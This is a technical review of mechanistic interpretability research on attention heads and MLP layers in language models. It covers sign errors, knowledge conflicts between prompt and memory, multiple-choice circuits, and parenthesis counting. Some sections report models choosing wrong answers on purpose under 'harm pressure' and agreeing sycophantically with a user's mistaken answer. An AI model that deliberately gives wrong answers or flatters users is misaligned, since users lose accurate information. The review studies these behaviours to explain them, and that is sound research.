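By the study's measure, sign errors are easiest to locate in Phi. The wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 97% of Phi's determinant errors and all of its integral errors. Yet the edit changed only 6 of 173 wrong minuses on determinants and 4 of 108 on integrals. The researchers had predicted this before scoring the test cases, but the edit had already changed few signs in the first batch, which they used to set the pass marks.

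One of two causes is that Phi's wrong signs have an unusually large lead. The median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, compared with about 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The full edit reduced Phi's lead to about 0.58 of its starting value, so a lead of 17.8 logits would still be about 10 after the edit. The only two signs that changed in this analysis had started 3.5 and 3.75 logits ahead.

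Second, support for the wrong sign is spread across many layers. Fifteen late MLP layers support the wrong sign on determinants, and the two that the researchers edited account for only 19% of that support. Removing all fifteen lowered the average lead by only 1.34 logits. The edit changed more signs at a much higher strength, flipping 12 of 57 determinant errors at α = 12. When the researchers calculated a separate strength for each case from its measured response, they changed 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integral errors.

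The edit therefore affects Phi's logits more than its answers. On determinants, the standard edit moved the lead of Phi's wrong minuses by an average of 8.80 logits, more than in any other model. The lead moved by an average of 4.52 logits in Llama and 0.68 in Mistral, yet about a third of the wrong minuses changed in both. Whether a sign changes depends heavily on its initial lead.

The size of the lead can be measured from an ordinary run, which shows both logits, although Agarwal and colleagues write that measuring either the lead or the sharing of work requires intervening. In both tasks, Llama, which has the clearest amplifier, changed at a higher rate than Qwen, which has the clearest stamps. These results do not support their proposal that the edit changes stamps more easily than amplifiers.

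### From location to control

A late peak in the lead is not enough to make an error easy to change. Agarwal and colleagues compared how often the lead peaks late with how often the edit works, to test the common assumption among researchers that finding where a model produces a behaviour also shows where to change it. The lead peaks late between 70% and 100% of the time in all ten combinations of model and task, while the edit works between 4% and 93% of the time in the test batch.

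However, this is a narrow test of location because it measures only how deep in the network the lead peaks, not how many layers produce it. Phi's errors peak very late, but fifteen layers contribute to them, so a measure of concentration might have ranked Phi last instead of first. The comparison also covers only five models and one kind of mistake.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap earlier, in a study of 652 facts stored in the model GPT-J. They located each fact by adding noise to the subject of the prompt, then restoring the internal values layer by layer to see where the right answer came back. Then they edited the weights of different layers to replace the fact with a false one. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Also accounting for where the fact seemed to be stored raised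 this to only 94.8%.

Changing a behaviour by editing a component also does not reliably show that the behaviour is located there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a single attention head where an edit changes a behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model, although other evidence does not place the behaviour there. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports that the neurons a gradient method ranks as important are often not the ones that control the behaviour.

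Testing a weak intervention can help predict a stronger one's effects more than locating where the behaviour arises. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 sets of questions to try to forecast whether pushing a model's residual stream in a chosen direction would change its answer to a question without disturbing related answers. Information about where and how clearly the model represented the answer added little to the forecasts. Measuring the effect of a weak push, at most 40% as strong as the ones they wanted to predict, improved them greatly.

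Some measurements do predict how well steering will work before it is tried. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the logit lens to 24 pairs of contrasting answers in five models. The more often the lens recovered the right answer from some middle or late layer, the more steering along the corresponding direction raised the target answer's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Information is much harder to use for steering when a separately trained classifier can extract it but the model's own output step cannot. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a case in medical questions where a classifier could detect one type of failure with over 80% accuracy, yet steering along the directions it had learned changed the model's accuracy by less than two percentage points either way.

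The sign direction comes from the output vectors, and the written sign is easy to read with the logit lens in Phi's late layers. Phi's signs would therefore probably have scored as easy to change on Billa's measure. The edit moved Phi's logits a long way toward the other sign, by 8.80, but the probabilities hardly changed because the wrong sign started 17.8 ahead.

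## Prompt against memory: heads that change sides with the input

Unlike the correct plus or minus sign in a calculation, the right answer to many questions depends on which source of information the model should trust. Suppose a prompt states "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing" and then repeats the sentence without its last word. The model learned "Paris" in training (the *stored answer*), but the prompt supplies "Beijing" (the *prompt's answer*). Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*.

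The stored answer is right when the prompt contains a falsehood, as here, but the prompt's answer is right when the prompt contains news from after the model's training. A head that always favours the stored answer would help in the first case and harm in the second, like the layer that always pushes toward a forbidden word. Earlier work had sorted heads into two fixed groups, but Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, report heads that favour the stored answer on one kind of prompt and the prompt's answer on another, although the stored answer is right on both.

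### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. Pythia-1.4B gave the capital it had memorized 43% of the time and the false capital in the prompt 26% of the time. It gave the memorized answer more often for countries that appear often in its training data.

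The researchers used direct logit attribution on 200 of these prompts to measure how strongly each of the model's 384 heads pushed toward one city over the other. They called heads that pushed toward the stored city *memory heads* and heads that pushed toward the prompt's city *in-context heads*, now usually *context heads*. Every head's role varied somewhat between batches of prompts. The researchers selected heads that pushed consistently in one direction, so their search was unlikely to pick out heads that change sides.

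When Yu and colleagues multiplied the values of one memory head, 15.7, by −0.7, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of stored answers fell from 43% to 4%. A negative factor reverses the head's output instead of removing it, so these figures exaggerate the head's normal importance. Strengthening the head raised the share of stored answers only to 50%.

The name "memory head" may also be too broad. Head 15.7's weights favour geographical words in general, and the same intervention failed on a dataset of mixed facts, where the model gave both the stored answer and the prompt's answer less often.

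Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found similar groups in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They first blocked attention from the last position to chosen words. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the stored answer more probable, and blocking attention to the country in the false sentence made the stored answer less probable. They then ranked the heads by importance for each answer. The top word in a memory head's output was much more often the stored answer, and a context head's top word was much more often the prompt's answer. They concluded that the two groups "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity".

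Removing heads strongly supported this division. When Jin and colleagues removed the heads that most opposed stored answers, the average share of stored answers across eight models rose from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing the heads that most opposed the prompt's answers raised the share of those answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked for other kinds of facts and for longer texts.

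However, these rankings could not reveal a head that supports different answers on different prompts. The first ranking used the absolute size of each head's estimated effect, which discards the effect's direction. The second, from path patching, kept the direction but averaged the effects over many prompts.

### Three levels of conflict

Li and colleagues tested whether a component's role survives a change in the strength of the conflict. They wrote three versions of each question:

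- With *no conflict*, the prompt only asks for the fact.
- With a *substitution conflict*, one sentence gives a false answer first.
- With a *coherent conflict*, a fluent paragraph elaborates on the falsehood, for example by describing Beijing as the heart of France.

The stored answer counts as right in all three. The researchers took questions about capitals that Gemma, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, answered correctly without a conflict. They then zeroed the output of one component at a time and measured the change in the stored answer's probability. The accuracy figures below cover all the questions about capitals.

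| Prompt | Gemma's accuracy | Stored answer's probability after removing a component |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 94.1% | falls for nearly all components |
| One false sentence | 15.1% | rises for some, falls for others |
| Coherent false paragraph | 1.1% | rises for nearly all components |

No whole layer's removal raised the stored answer's probability in all three conditions. Removing only the MLP did so in one of the 26 layers, and removing only the attention module (all of a layer's heads) did so in six. Li and colleagues conclude that a component's influence depends on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

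Part of this pattern could appear even if no component changed its role. Without a conflict, "Paris" is very probable, so damage to the model is more likely to lower that probability than raise it. After the false paragraph, the probability of "Paris" is only about 0.03, so damage that merely makes the model less certain will tend to raise it.

### Two heads that reverse

Li and colleagues removed attention heads individually and selected the four whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the prompt contained one false sentence. They then removed each of the four when the prompt contained a false paragraph instead. The table gives the average changes in probability.

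| Head removed | Prompt's answer, one sentence | Prompt's answer, paragraph | Stored answer, one sentence | Stored answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

These figures show the effect of removing a head, so the head's normal influence has the opposite sign. After one false sentence, removing 9.3 makes "Beijing" more probable, so the head normally makes "Beijing" less probable and supports "Paris". All four are therefore memory heads in that condition. An early version of *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* labels them "context heads", but the published version calls them "memory heads", which fits the figures.

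After a false paragraph, heads 8.0 and 15.6 still act as memory heads, but 9.3 and 13.5 act as context heads. A change in the right answer can't explain this reversal, because "Paris" is right in both conditions. The selection of extreme cases can't fully explain it either. Heads chosen for an unusually large effect in one condition will usually have a smaller effect in another, but the effect of 9.3 reversed direction and grew in size from 0.13 to 0.17.

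The reversal is still weaker evidence than it looks. After a false paragraph, removing almost any module raises the stored answer's probability, so 9.3 and 13.5 behave like most of the model. The effects of 8.0 and 15.6 stay steady, so the condition alone does not determine the sign, but measuring each head's contribution to the logit difference would be a better test. Ablation also measures only a head's total effect, and because 9.3 and 13.5 are near the middle of the network, later components could account for much of the change.

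The comparison is also between two kinds of prompt, not between successes and failures, and Gemma gets most prompts of each kind wrong. The two heads show that a component's influence can reverse from one kind to the other.

Li and colleagues did not report where these heads attend, so we don't know what causes the reversal. A head with fixed copying machinery could attend to "France" after one sentence and to "Beijing" after a paragraph that repeats the name. The head could also be an amplifier, which strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes one head that can turn a country into its capital by itself, and another that can't but acts as an amplifier. For an amplifier to explain head 9.3, "Paris" would have to be ahead at layer 9 after one false sentence, even though "Beijing" is usually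 the final answer.

Heads 8.0 and 15.6 may not be retrieving facts. Removing 8.0 after one false sentence raises the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.18 but lowers that of the stored answer by only 0.03, so most of the gain comes from other words. Copy suppression would produce a similar imbalance, and Campregher and colleagues found that it explained the effect of heads credited with promoting facts.

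### Why removing more heads can help less

If a head's role depends on its input, changing one head may alter the role of a later one. Li and colleagues gave the model a false paragraph and measured how much removing each head raised the probability of the model's stored answer. They ranked the heads by this increase, then removed several together on questions they had not used for the ranking.

| Heads removed | Probability of the stored answer |
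|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Removing ten heads helped less than removing three, although each had looked harmful when tested alone. Li and colleagues suggest that removing the earlier heads changes the input to the later ones, so some of the later heads no longer do harm. Simpler possible explanations are that some of the lower-ranked heads were never harmful, since the ranking came from a small sample, and that removing ten heads does general damage.

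*Just Run Twice*, their method for correcting the model, is designed to avoid this interaction. It first scales each head's output up and down on four examples that cover the different kinds of conflict. It keeps only heads whose scaling does not reduce the desired answer's probability in any condition, and selects the best five or ten of these for each direction of scaling.

The model then processes the prompt twice. The first run is normal and saves the selected heads' outputs. The second run adds a multiple of each saved output to the head's current output. If h is the current output, h₀ the saved one and β the chosen strength, the two approaches are:

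- one run: h becomes h + βh
- two runs: h becomes h + βh₀

The two edits are identical for the earliest selected head, because no earlier edit has changed its input. They differ for later heads. If an earlier edit has turned a later head from harmful to helpful, the one-run edit with a negative β suppresses its helpful output, whereas the two-run edit subtracts the head's original harmful output.

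The next table gives the share of Gemma's answers that were correct, averaged over six kinds of facts. Every intervention used heads selected with only facts about capitals.

| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Removing heads (Jin and colleagues) | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Scaling heads in one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
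| Scaling heads with two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The second run used the same selected heads and improved accuracy after a false paragraph by 20.7 points. This supports the idea that the edits interact, since a poor choice of heads would affect both methods. However, the advantage varied between models, at 11.0 points in Llama 3 and only 3.1 in Olmo.

The method's success is also evidence that some heads always support the same side, since it uses only heads with a consistent effect in all three conditions. The older method of removing heads raised Gemma's accuracy on capitals after a false paragraph from 1.1% to 88.1%, but accuracy on questions about who wrote a book stayed at zero. Fixed groups of memory and context heads may therefore be a fair description for one kind of fact but not across several.

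Li and colleagues also ran the method in the opposite direction, on tasks where the prompt is right and the model's memory is wrong. In one task, the model has to end a saying with an unusual word, such as "early" after "Better late than". Across five such tasks, Gemma's average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.2%. A head that favours stored answers has negative polarity in these tasks, even if it would have positive polarity in a prompt that gives a false capital.

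### How one head can learn both jobs

Li and colleagues explain how one head could come to support both answers with a small mathematical model. It is a transformer with two layers, one head in each and no MLP layers, and it learns two tasks:

- In *factual recall*, the input contains a subject, such as "capital of China", among unrelated tokens and ends with a query token q. The right answer is the fact that belongs to the subject.
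- In *induction*, q appears once in the middle, followed by some token b, and once more at the end. The right answer is b, the token that followed q before.

At each position, the first head records the preceding token. At the final q, the second head attends to subjects and to positions that follow an earlier q. Its value matrix copies ordinary tokens but maps a subject to its associated fact. One head can therefore solve both tasks perfectly, as long as each input belongs to only one of them.

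A conflict arises when an input contains both a subject and an earlier q followed by b. Let C₁ be the strength with which the second head's query matches the position after q, and C₂ the strength with which it matches the subject. Let C₃ be the strength with which it copies b, and C₄ the strength with which it writes the stored fact. For an input of T tokens, the head adds approximately

C₃ · exp(C₁) / Z to the prompt's answer b, and

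C₄ · exp(C₂) / Z to the stored answer,

where Z = exp(C₁) + exp(C₂) + T − 2. The stored answer wins if C₄ · exp(C₂) is larger than C₃ · exp(C₁).

Some invented numbers show how the second head's influence can reverse while its weights stay the same. With C₃ = C₄ = 10, exp(C₁) = 20, exp(C₂) = 5 and T = 12, the second head adds 5.7 to the prompt's answer and 1.4 to the stored one, so its contribution toward the stored answer is −4.3. If we remove the first head, the second can no longer identify which token followed q. It then adds 0.6 to the prompt's answer and 3.1 to the stored one, a contribution of +2.5.

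Removing both heads would leave neither answer with any support, so the model would guess. The two-run method instead subtracts the second head's original output from its new one. This leaves −5.1 for the prompt's answer and +1.7 for the stored answer, so the model answers from memory.

Li and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can produce such a head. In a simplified model with the first head already in place, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors) forms both abilities in the second head. Training rewards both, and both tasks end with the same query token. But this model has only one head in its second layer, so that head has to learn both tasks. The proof doesn't show that training would combine them in a model with hundreds of heads to share them.

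The proof also doesn't predict which prompts will reverse a head's influence, because the four strengths are constants. Repeating the false statement can reverse it, even though the head performs the same operation. If exp(C₁) is 3, exp(C₂) is 5 and C₃ equals C₄, the head favours the stored answer by 5 to 3 when the false statement appears once. A second copy gives the prompt's answer twice the attention, so the head favours that answer by 6 to 5.

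### Newer tests of prompt against memory

Real models are highly sensitive to such repetition. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the 2023 experiments on capitals with 31 models. In the Pythia family, models of every size favoured the false capital on 85% to 97% of prompts when it was stated twice instead of once.

A coherent false paragraph also raised the share of answers that matched the prompt in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. But the effect did not always depend on the paragraph's content. In Pythia-2.8B, placing about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share from 29% to 93%. In many of the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same text lowered it by up to 38.8 points.

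The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Qwen3-14B never preferred the stored capital when the prompt was laid out as a question and answer, but did so 95% of the time when an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" replaced the question.

These results make the comparison of heads in Gemma harder to interpret. The one-sentence and paragraph prompts differ in length, in how often they mention the false answer and in how they phrase the question. Any of these differences could have reversed the effects of heads 9.3 and 13.5. Fouilhé and colleagues did not test individual heads, so their results suggest possible causes but don't show which one is responsible.

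Another 2026 study, *From Architecture to Output*, suggests that attention matters more for producing the prompt's answer than the stored one. It compares Pythia, which uses attention, with Mamba, which instead carries information forward in a running summary. Both were trained on the same data. In texts of 31 lines, Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters repeated a planted falsehood at least 94.6% of the time. They gave the stored answer at most 4.2% of the time, compared with 20% to 68% for Mamba models.

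Removing attention made no clear difference to recall when the prompt contained no planted falsehood, but that test was too hard to be informative. The 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba each answered only 3 of 200 questions correctly. The comparison is also between whole models, so it can't show whether any single head supports right answers on some inputs and wrong answers on others.

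### When text and image disagree

Vision-language models also take images as input, and these can conflict with the text or with what the model learned in training. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests the second kind of conflict, using questions that ask for the learned knowledge. Five models answered 86% to 96% of questions correctly when there was no conflict, but only 17.7% to 55.7% when there was, because they tended to report what the image showed. A component that promotes the content of the image is therefore harmful in this task.

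In the next two studies, the image supports the right answer. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions with a false premise, such as questions about an object that is not in the picture. A model *hallucinates* here if its answer accepts the premise.

The researchers ran each model on the same image with a misleading question and with a neutral one. They copied one head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run and measured how far the model's output shifted from the hallucinated answer toward the factual one. Each head's score was its average shift over 256 examples. They called heads with positive scores *driving heads*, because the misleading question makes them push the output toward the hallucination, and heads with negative scores *resisting heads*. The driving heads'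 total score was about 1.5 times the resisting heads' total in magnitude, but the resistance was concentrated in fewer heads.

You can't tell from a head's score whether its contribution changes sign. Suppose a head adds 3 to the factual answer's lead after a neutral question and 1 after a misleading one. Copying its neutral output into the misleading run raises that lead by 2, so the head counts as a driving head even though it supports the right answer both times. Averaging over 256 examples could also hide a head that drives hallucinations on some examples and resists them on others.

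Jiang and colleagues also tested the groups by setting their outputs to zero. On misleading questions, removing driving heads reduced hallucination in all five models, for example from 44.4% to 22.4% in LLaVA-NeXT, while removing resisting heads increased it. Removing random heads had little effect.

Indirect evidence suggests that the driving heads, as a group, can support right answers on ordinary questions and wrong ones on misleading questions. The researchers built a correction that switches these heads off only when a classifier detects a conflict. On questions without a false premise, it still reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 68.8% in InternVL3 and from 63.4% to 56.9% in LLaVA. The classifier must therefore have detected conflicts where there were none, and switching the heads off turned some right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy stayed within two points in the other three models,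 and the study does not show a reversal in any individual head.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, define a head's role by where it attends. At each generated token, they measured how a head divides its attention between the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own earlier output. A head's *faithful role* is its average division on tokens that the image supports. For example, one generated caption correctly mentions a cat but also mentions an elephant that is not in the image. The heads stayed close to their faithful roles at "cat", but many departed from them at "elephant".

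Estimates of the heads' faithful roles from separate halves of the data had correlations of at least 0.9999 in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. This shows that the averages are reliable and that heads differ greatly from one another, but an individual head could still vary a good deal from token to token.

The departures on hallucinated tokens were also consistent. The 10% of heads that changed most in one half of the data accounted for 21% to 33% of the total change in the other half, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance. A simple classifier that used every head's departure from its role detected hallucinations well, with an average score of 93.23 across six models and four benchmarks. (The score is the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing gives 50 and perfect detection gives 100.)

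The "break" in a head's role is a change in its attention shares, which cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the head then pushed toward the right answer or away from it. A shift of attention can reverse a head's contribution, as in GPT-2's Name Movers, or only weaken it.

One correlation does reverse sign in their results. Attention to the image goes with more hallucination in one of the two tasks they studied, captions and yes-or-no questions, and with less in the other. In the yes-or-no test, they also fed the models both "Yes" and "No" as answers to every question, so some of the hallucinated tokens were not mistakes the model would have made itself.

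## Multiple-choice questions with harmful context: heads drawn away from the correct option

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to see how a change in a head's attention affects the answer, because each option has its own place in the text and its own letter. If a head moves its attention from the correct option to a wrong one, it should start to support the wrong letter. Researchers at Anthropic reported this shift in one of the company's models, which often chose the wrong option when the prompt suggested that the user would use the right one to do harm.

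### How a model picks a letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then write its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied mainly the second step, in Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The prompts ended with "Answer: (", so the next token had to be a letter. Direct logit attribution showed that 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the right letter.

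The most informative heads worked in two stages:

1. *Content gatherers* attend from the last position to the end of the correct option's text. Their output enters the queries of later heads.
2. *Correct letter heads* use those queries to attend to that option's letter, and raise its logit.

Lieberum and colleagues also calculated what the correct letter heads would write if they attended to only one letter. The result was nearly the same whichever option was right, so these heads copy the letter they attend to, much as GPT-2's Name Movers copy names. Other components tended to favor particular letters. Some heads mostly attended to one fixed letter, and most of the MLP layers strongly supported one or two letters when those were right, but had little effect or even did harm when another letter was right.

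When the researchers patched the 45 components one at a time, almost all of them had a negative total effect on questions where B was right. Taken at face value, this would mean that nearly the whole circuit reverses its effect for one letter. The researchers suspected that self-repair had distorted the measurement, but the result remains unexplained.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that components have similarly distinct roles in smaller open models. In Olmo 7B Instruct, a single head in layer 24 carries most of the information about which option to choose, and a few later heads raise the score of that option's letter. The MLP layers raise the scores of all four letters about equally.

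### How pairs of features set an attention score

A head divides its attention according to a score for each position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain these scores by splitting the residual stream into features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that also found the "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2. The score for one option is then

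score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ Wᵢⱼ + other terms.

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the position the head attends from (the query side), and bⱼ is the strength of feature j on the option (the key side). Wᵢⱼ is a fixed number computed from the head's query and key matrices. Together, the two features raise the score when Wᵢⱼ is positive and lower it when Wᵢⱼ is negative. The other terms cover constant biases and whatever the features don't capture.

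In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to say whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. "Correct answer" features are active on 1945, and other features at the last position are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Together, these features raise the score of 1945. Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by weakening the "correct answer" features on 1945 and adding them to a wrong option.

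The formula explains each score separately, but attention depends on how the scores compare. An option can lose attention because its own score falls or because another option's score rises.

### What a statement of harmful intent changes

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, it answered 62 correctly (48.1%). They call this effect *harm pressure* and present their findings as preliminary. The base model, the version before post-training, still answered every question correctly.

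With two options, guessing would score about 50%, and a model that always withheld the right answer would score zero. We therefore can't tell from the overall accuracy whether Haiku reliably withholds the right answer on about half of the questions or chooses almost at random on all of them.

Goel and colleagues examined Haiku's *answer selection heads*, which attend to an option and carry its letter forward. When the question has harmful context, the "correct answer" features still raise the correct option's score, but a second pair of features counteracts them. One responds to harmful phrases and is active on the option's text. The other, called "refuse and redirect", is active at the reading position. In ordinary conversations, it responds when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

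In a typical answer selection head, the interaction between these two features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. "Refuse and redirect" hardly interacted with the "correct answer" features. The heads thus seem to attend less to text that looks harmful, which in these questions is often the correct option. If the wrong option looked more harmful, the same interaction should favour the right answer.

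In a causal test, counteracting the refusal-related signal restored most of the lost accuracy and returned the heads' attention to the correct option, which supports this account. A shift in a head's attention does not necessarily mean that the head affects the output much. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), one head's attention shifted more than any other's when the prompt made a model sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user, but removing that head barely changed the output.

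The harm-pressure account is incomplete, because parts of the residual stream that the features do not capture also interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways that nobody yet understands.

### Does the model still represent the correct option?

Goel and colleagues tested whether Haiku chooses the wrong option because the harmful context changes which option it represents as correct. They added up the activation of the "correct answer" feature over the text of each option. Harmful intent lowered the total for the correct option, but it still exceeded the wrong option's total in 93% of cases.

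If that percentage covers all 129 questions, there were about nine exceptions. Even if all nine were among Haiku's 67 errors, the feature still favoured the correct option in about 58 of them. Most of the errors therefore don't seem to come from misjudging which option is correct. But the feature is only a proxy for that judgement, and the researchers named it by interpreting where it is active.

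The heads often attended more to the wrong option than to the correct one, so the problem begins at the heads or before them. If it began in a later component, such as the final MLP layer, the heads would have continued to attend mainly to the correct option.

### The same copying with a weaker or opposite effect

An answer selection head can keep copying in the same way whether its effect on the right answer reverses or only weakens. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the letter of the option it attends to, and divides all its attention between the two options. These invented scores show what a stronger harm signal could do:

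| Harm signal | Score of correct option | Score of wrong option | Attention to correct option | Contribution toward right letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88% | +1.5 |
| Weak | 1.5 | 0.7 | 69% | +0.8 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.7 | 45% | −0.2 |

The copying step is the same in all three rows, but only the last row contains a polarity flip, which is small. Haiku's heads seem to resemble the last row. Goel and colleagues describe the heads' attention as muddled, because the heads attend about equally to both options and often slightly more to the wrong one.

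The data are therefore better evidence that the heads' support for the right answer fell sharply than that the heads pushed strongly against it. Their contribution probably did turn negative on many questions, but Goel and colleagues don't report how many, or how much each head added to either letter. They also don't compare the heads on the 62 right answers with the heads on the 67 errors. Even a slight push toward the wrong letter could decide the answer if later components amplified it.

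The evidence that copying is unchanged comes mostly from other prompts. A head's copying matrix is the same on every prompt, but the information stored at an option could change. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of Haiku's answer selection heads on a wider range of text, including a sentiment task and a dialogue. In every example they analysed, the head copied content stored at the position it attended to, but the way it selected that position varied.

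None of the texts that most strongly activated this head were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues suggest that the head generally repeats content the model has marked as relevant, but they checked only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced that it has a single function.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) provides a more direct test, though with persuasive text instead of harmful intent. The study describes "decision heads" that copy whichever option they attend to. When persuasion had changed a model's answer, the researchers restored only these heads' original attention and left the values unchanged. The results suggest that redirected attention was a major cause of the changed answers.

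### A clearer reversal when the user is wrong

A user's mistaken opinion can redirect heads more strongly than harmful intent does. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct science questions with four options. In one version of each prompt, the user claimed that a particular wrong letter was the answer. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without this claim but answered with the user's letter when the claim was included.

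Patching individual heads revealed a group from layer 17 onward that retrieves the answer. A simple classifier could identify the correct answer from these heads' outputs when the prompt contained no opinion, but could identify the user's answer instead when the user stated a wrong opinion.

As a control, the researchers swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so the model was right to change its letter. Across the later heads, each head's effect on this justified change correlated at 0.85 with its effect on the sycophantic change. The same heads can thus promote "B" because it is correct or because the user wrongly proposed it.

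The misdirection starts earlier, around layer 12, where heads that have little to do with ordinary answer retrieval begin moving information about the user's opinion to the last position. Among heads before layer 17, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.26. Removing a few of these *opinion heads* eliminated most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. This explanation is fuller than the one for heads that switch which answer they support in knowledge conflicts, because the signal that redirects the later heads has been traced to its source.

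Some of the contrast with harm pressure comes from the choice of questions. Chen and colleagues studied only cases where the model switched to the wrong answer, whereas Goel and colleagues' 129 questions include 62 on which Haiku stayed correct. Haiku's heads might show a clearer reversal in a separate analysis of the errors.

### Can a "correct answer" feature explain multiple-choice ability?

The account of Haiku's heads relies on features that mark an option as correct. A blog post, *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that such features can't be the main explanation for how models answer multiple-choice questions. Heads can't attend to later text, so if the options come before the question, no feature on the correct option can mark it as correct. The same problem arises when the question is which of two rock-paper-scissors hands wins, because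 the first hand can't be judged without the second.

The author tested this with Llama 3 models, placing the question before or after the options. Three combinations of model and question type reached at least 90% accuracy in both orders. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, scored 98.6% on easy science questions with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. For each combination, the author listed the heads that together supplied 80% of the direct effect on the right answer. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical, and the strongest heads appeared in the same sequence. Since a "correct answer" feature can't work with the options first, the author concluded that these models mainly use another mechanism in both orders.

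The author acknowledges several weaknesses in this argument:

- The tests covered only Llama 3 models.
- A list of heads gives an incomplete picture of a mechanism.
- A "correct answer" feature could act indirectly, or through the same heads that the model uses when the options come first.
- Models might still use the feature for some questions, or as an aid to another mechanism.

The third point is especially serious because measuring direct effects misses earlier heads, such as Chinchilla's content gatherers. Those heads could find the correct option differently in each order, even if the same final heads wrote the letter.

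The question selection also favours the objection because it leaves out cases where the model needs to read the question first. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1-8B scored 91.6% with the question first but 55.2% with it last. We would expect a drop this large if the model relied on marking options as it read them, although an unfamiliar format could also cause it.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) provide more direct evidence for such a signal in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. Using prompts with the question first, they trained a classifier on the residual stream at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. The classifier gave them a single direction that tracks the choice.

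They then took two prompts with different right answers, for example A in the first and B in the second. They copied only the values along this direction at both options from the first prompt into the second, matching the options by letter. This restored 75% to 87% of the difference in A's logit between the prompts in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the models in the blog post, and 38% to 45% in Qwen3-8B. A signal on the options can therefore influence the answer when the question comes first, even though the model must find the answer another way when the question comes last.

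## Counting and parentheses: errors credited to different components

An answer selection head starts to support the wrong letter when it attends to a wrong option, but many errors may occur without any component reversing its role like this. Some components could always push toward right answers and others toward wrong ones, and the model would make a mistake whenever the second group outweighed the first. Studies of two simple skills, closing parentheses and counting, explain errors this way, but their data only partly support the explanation because several of the components to which they attribute wrong answers also produce right ones.

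### Sound and faulty mechanisms

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on short lines of Python code. After "print(str(str(454", for example, the model must close three parentheses. All seven models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so each prompt has one right token and three wrong candidates. The models almost always closed one or two parentheses correctly, but many failed at three or four.

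The researchers measured how much each attention head and neuron separately raised the score of each of the four tokens. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it scored the right token at least as high as every wrong one. A component that was correct on at least 70% of prompts for two or more of the four lengths counted as part of a *sound mechanism*. They attributed errors to *faulty mechanisms*, which are reliable on a narrower range of inputs or on none.

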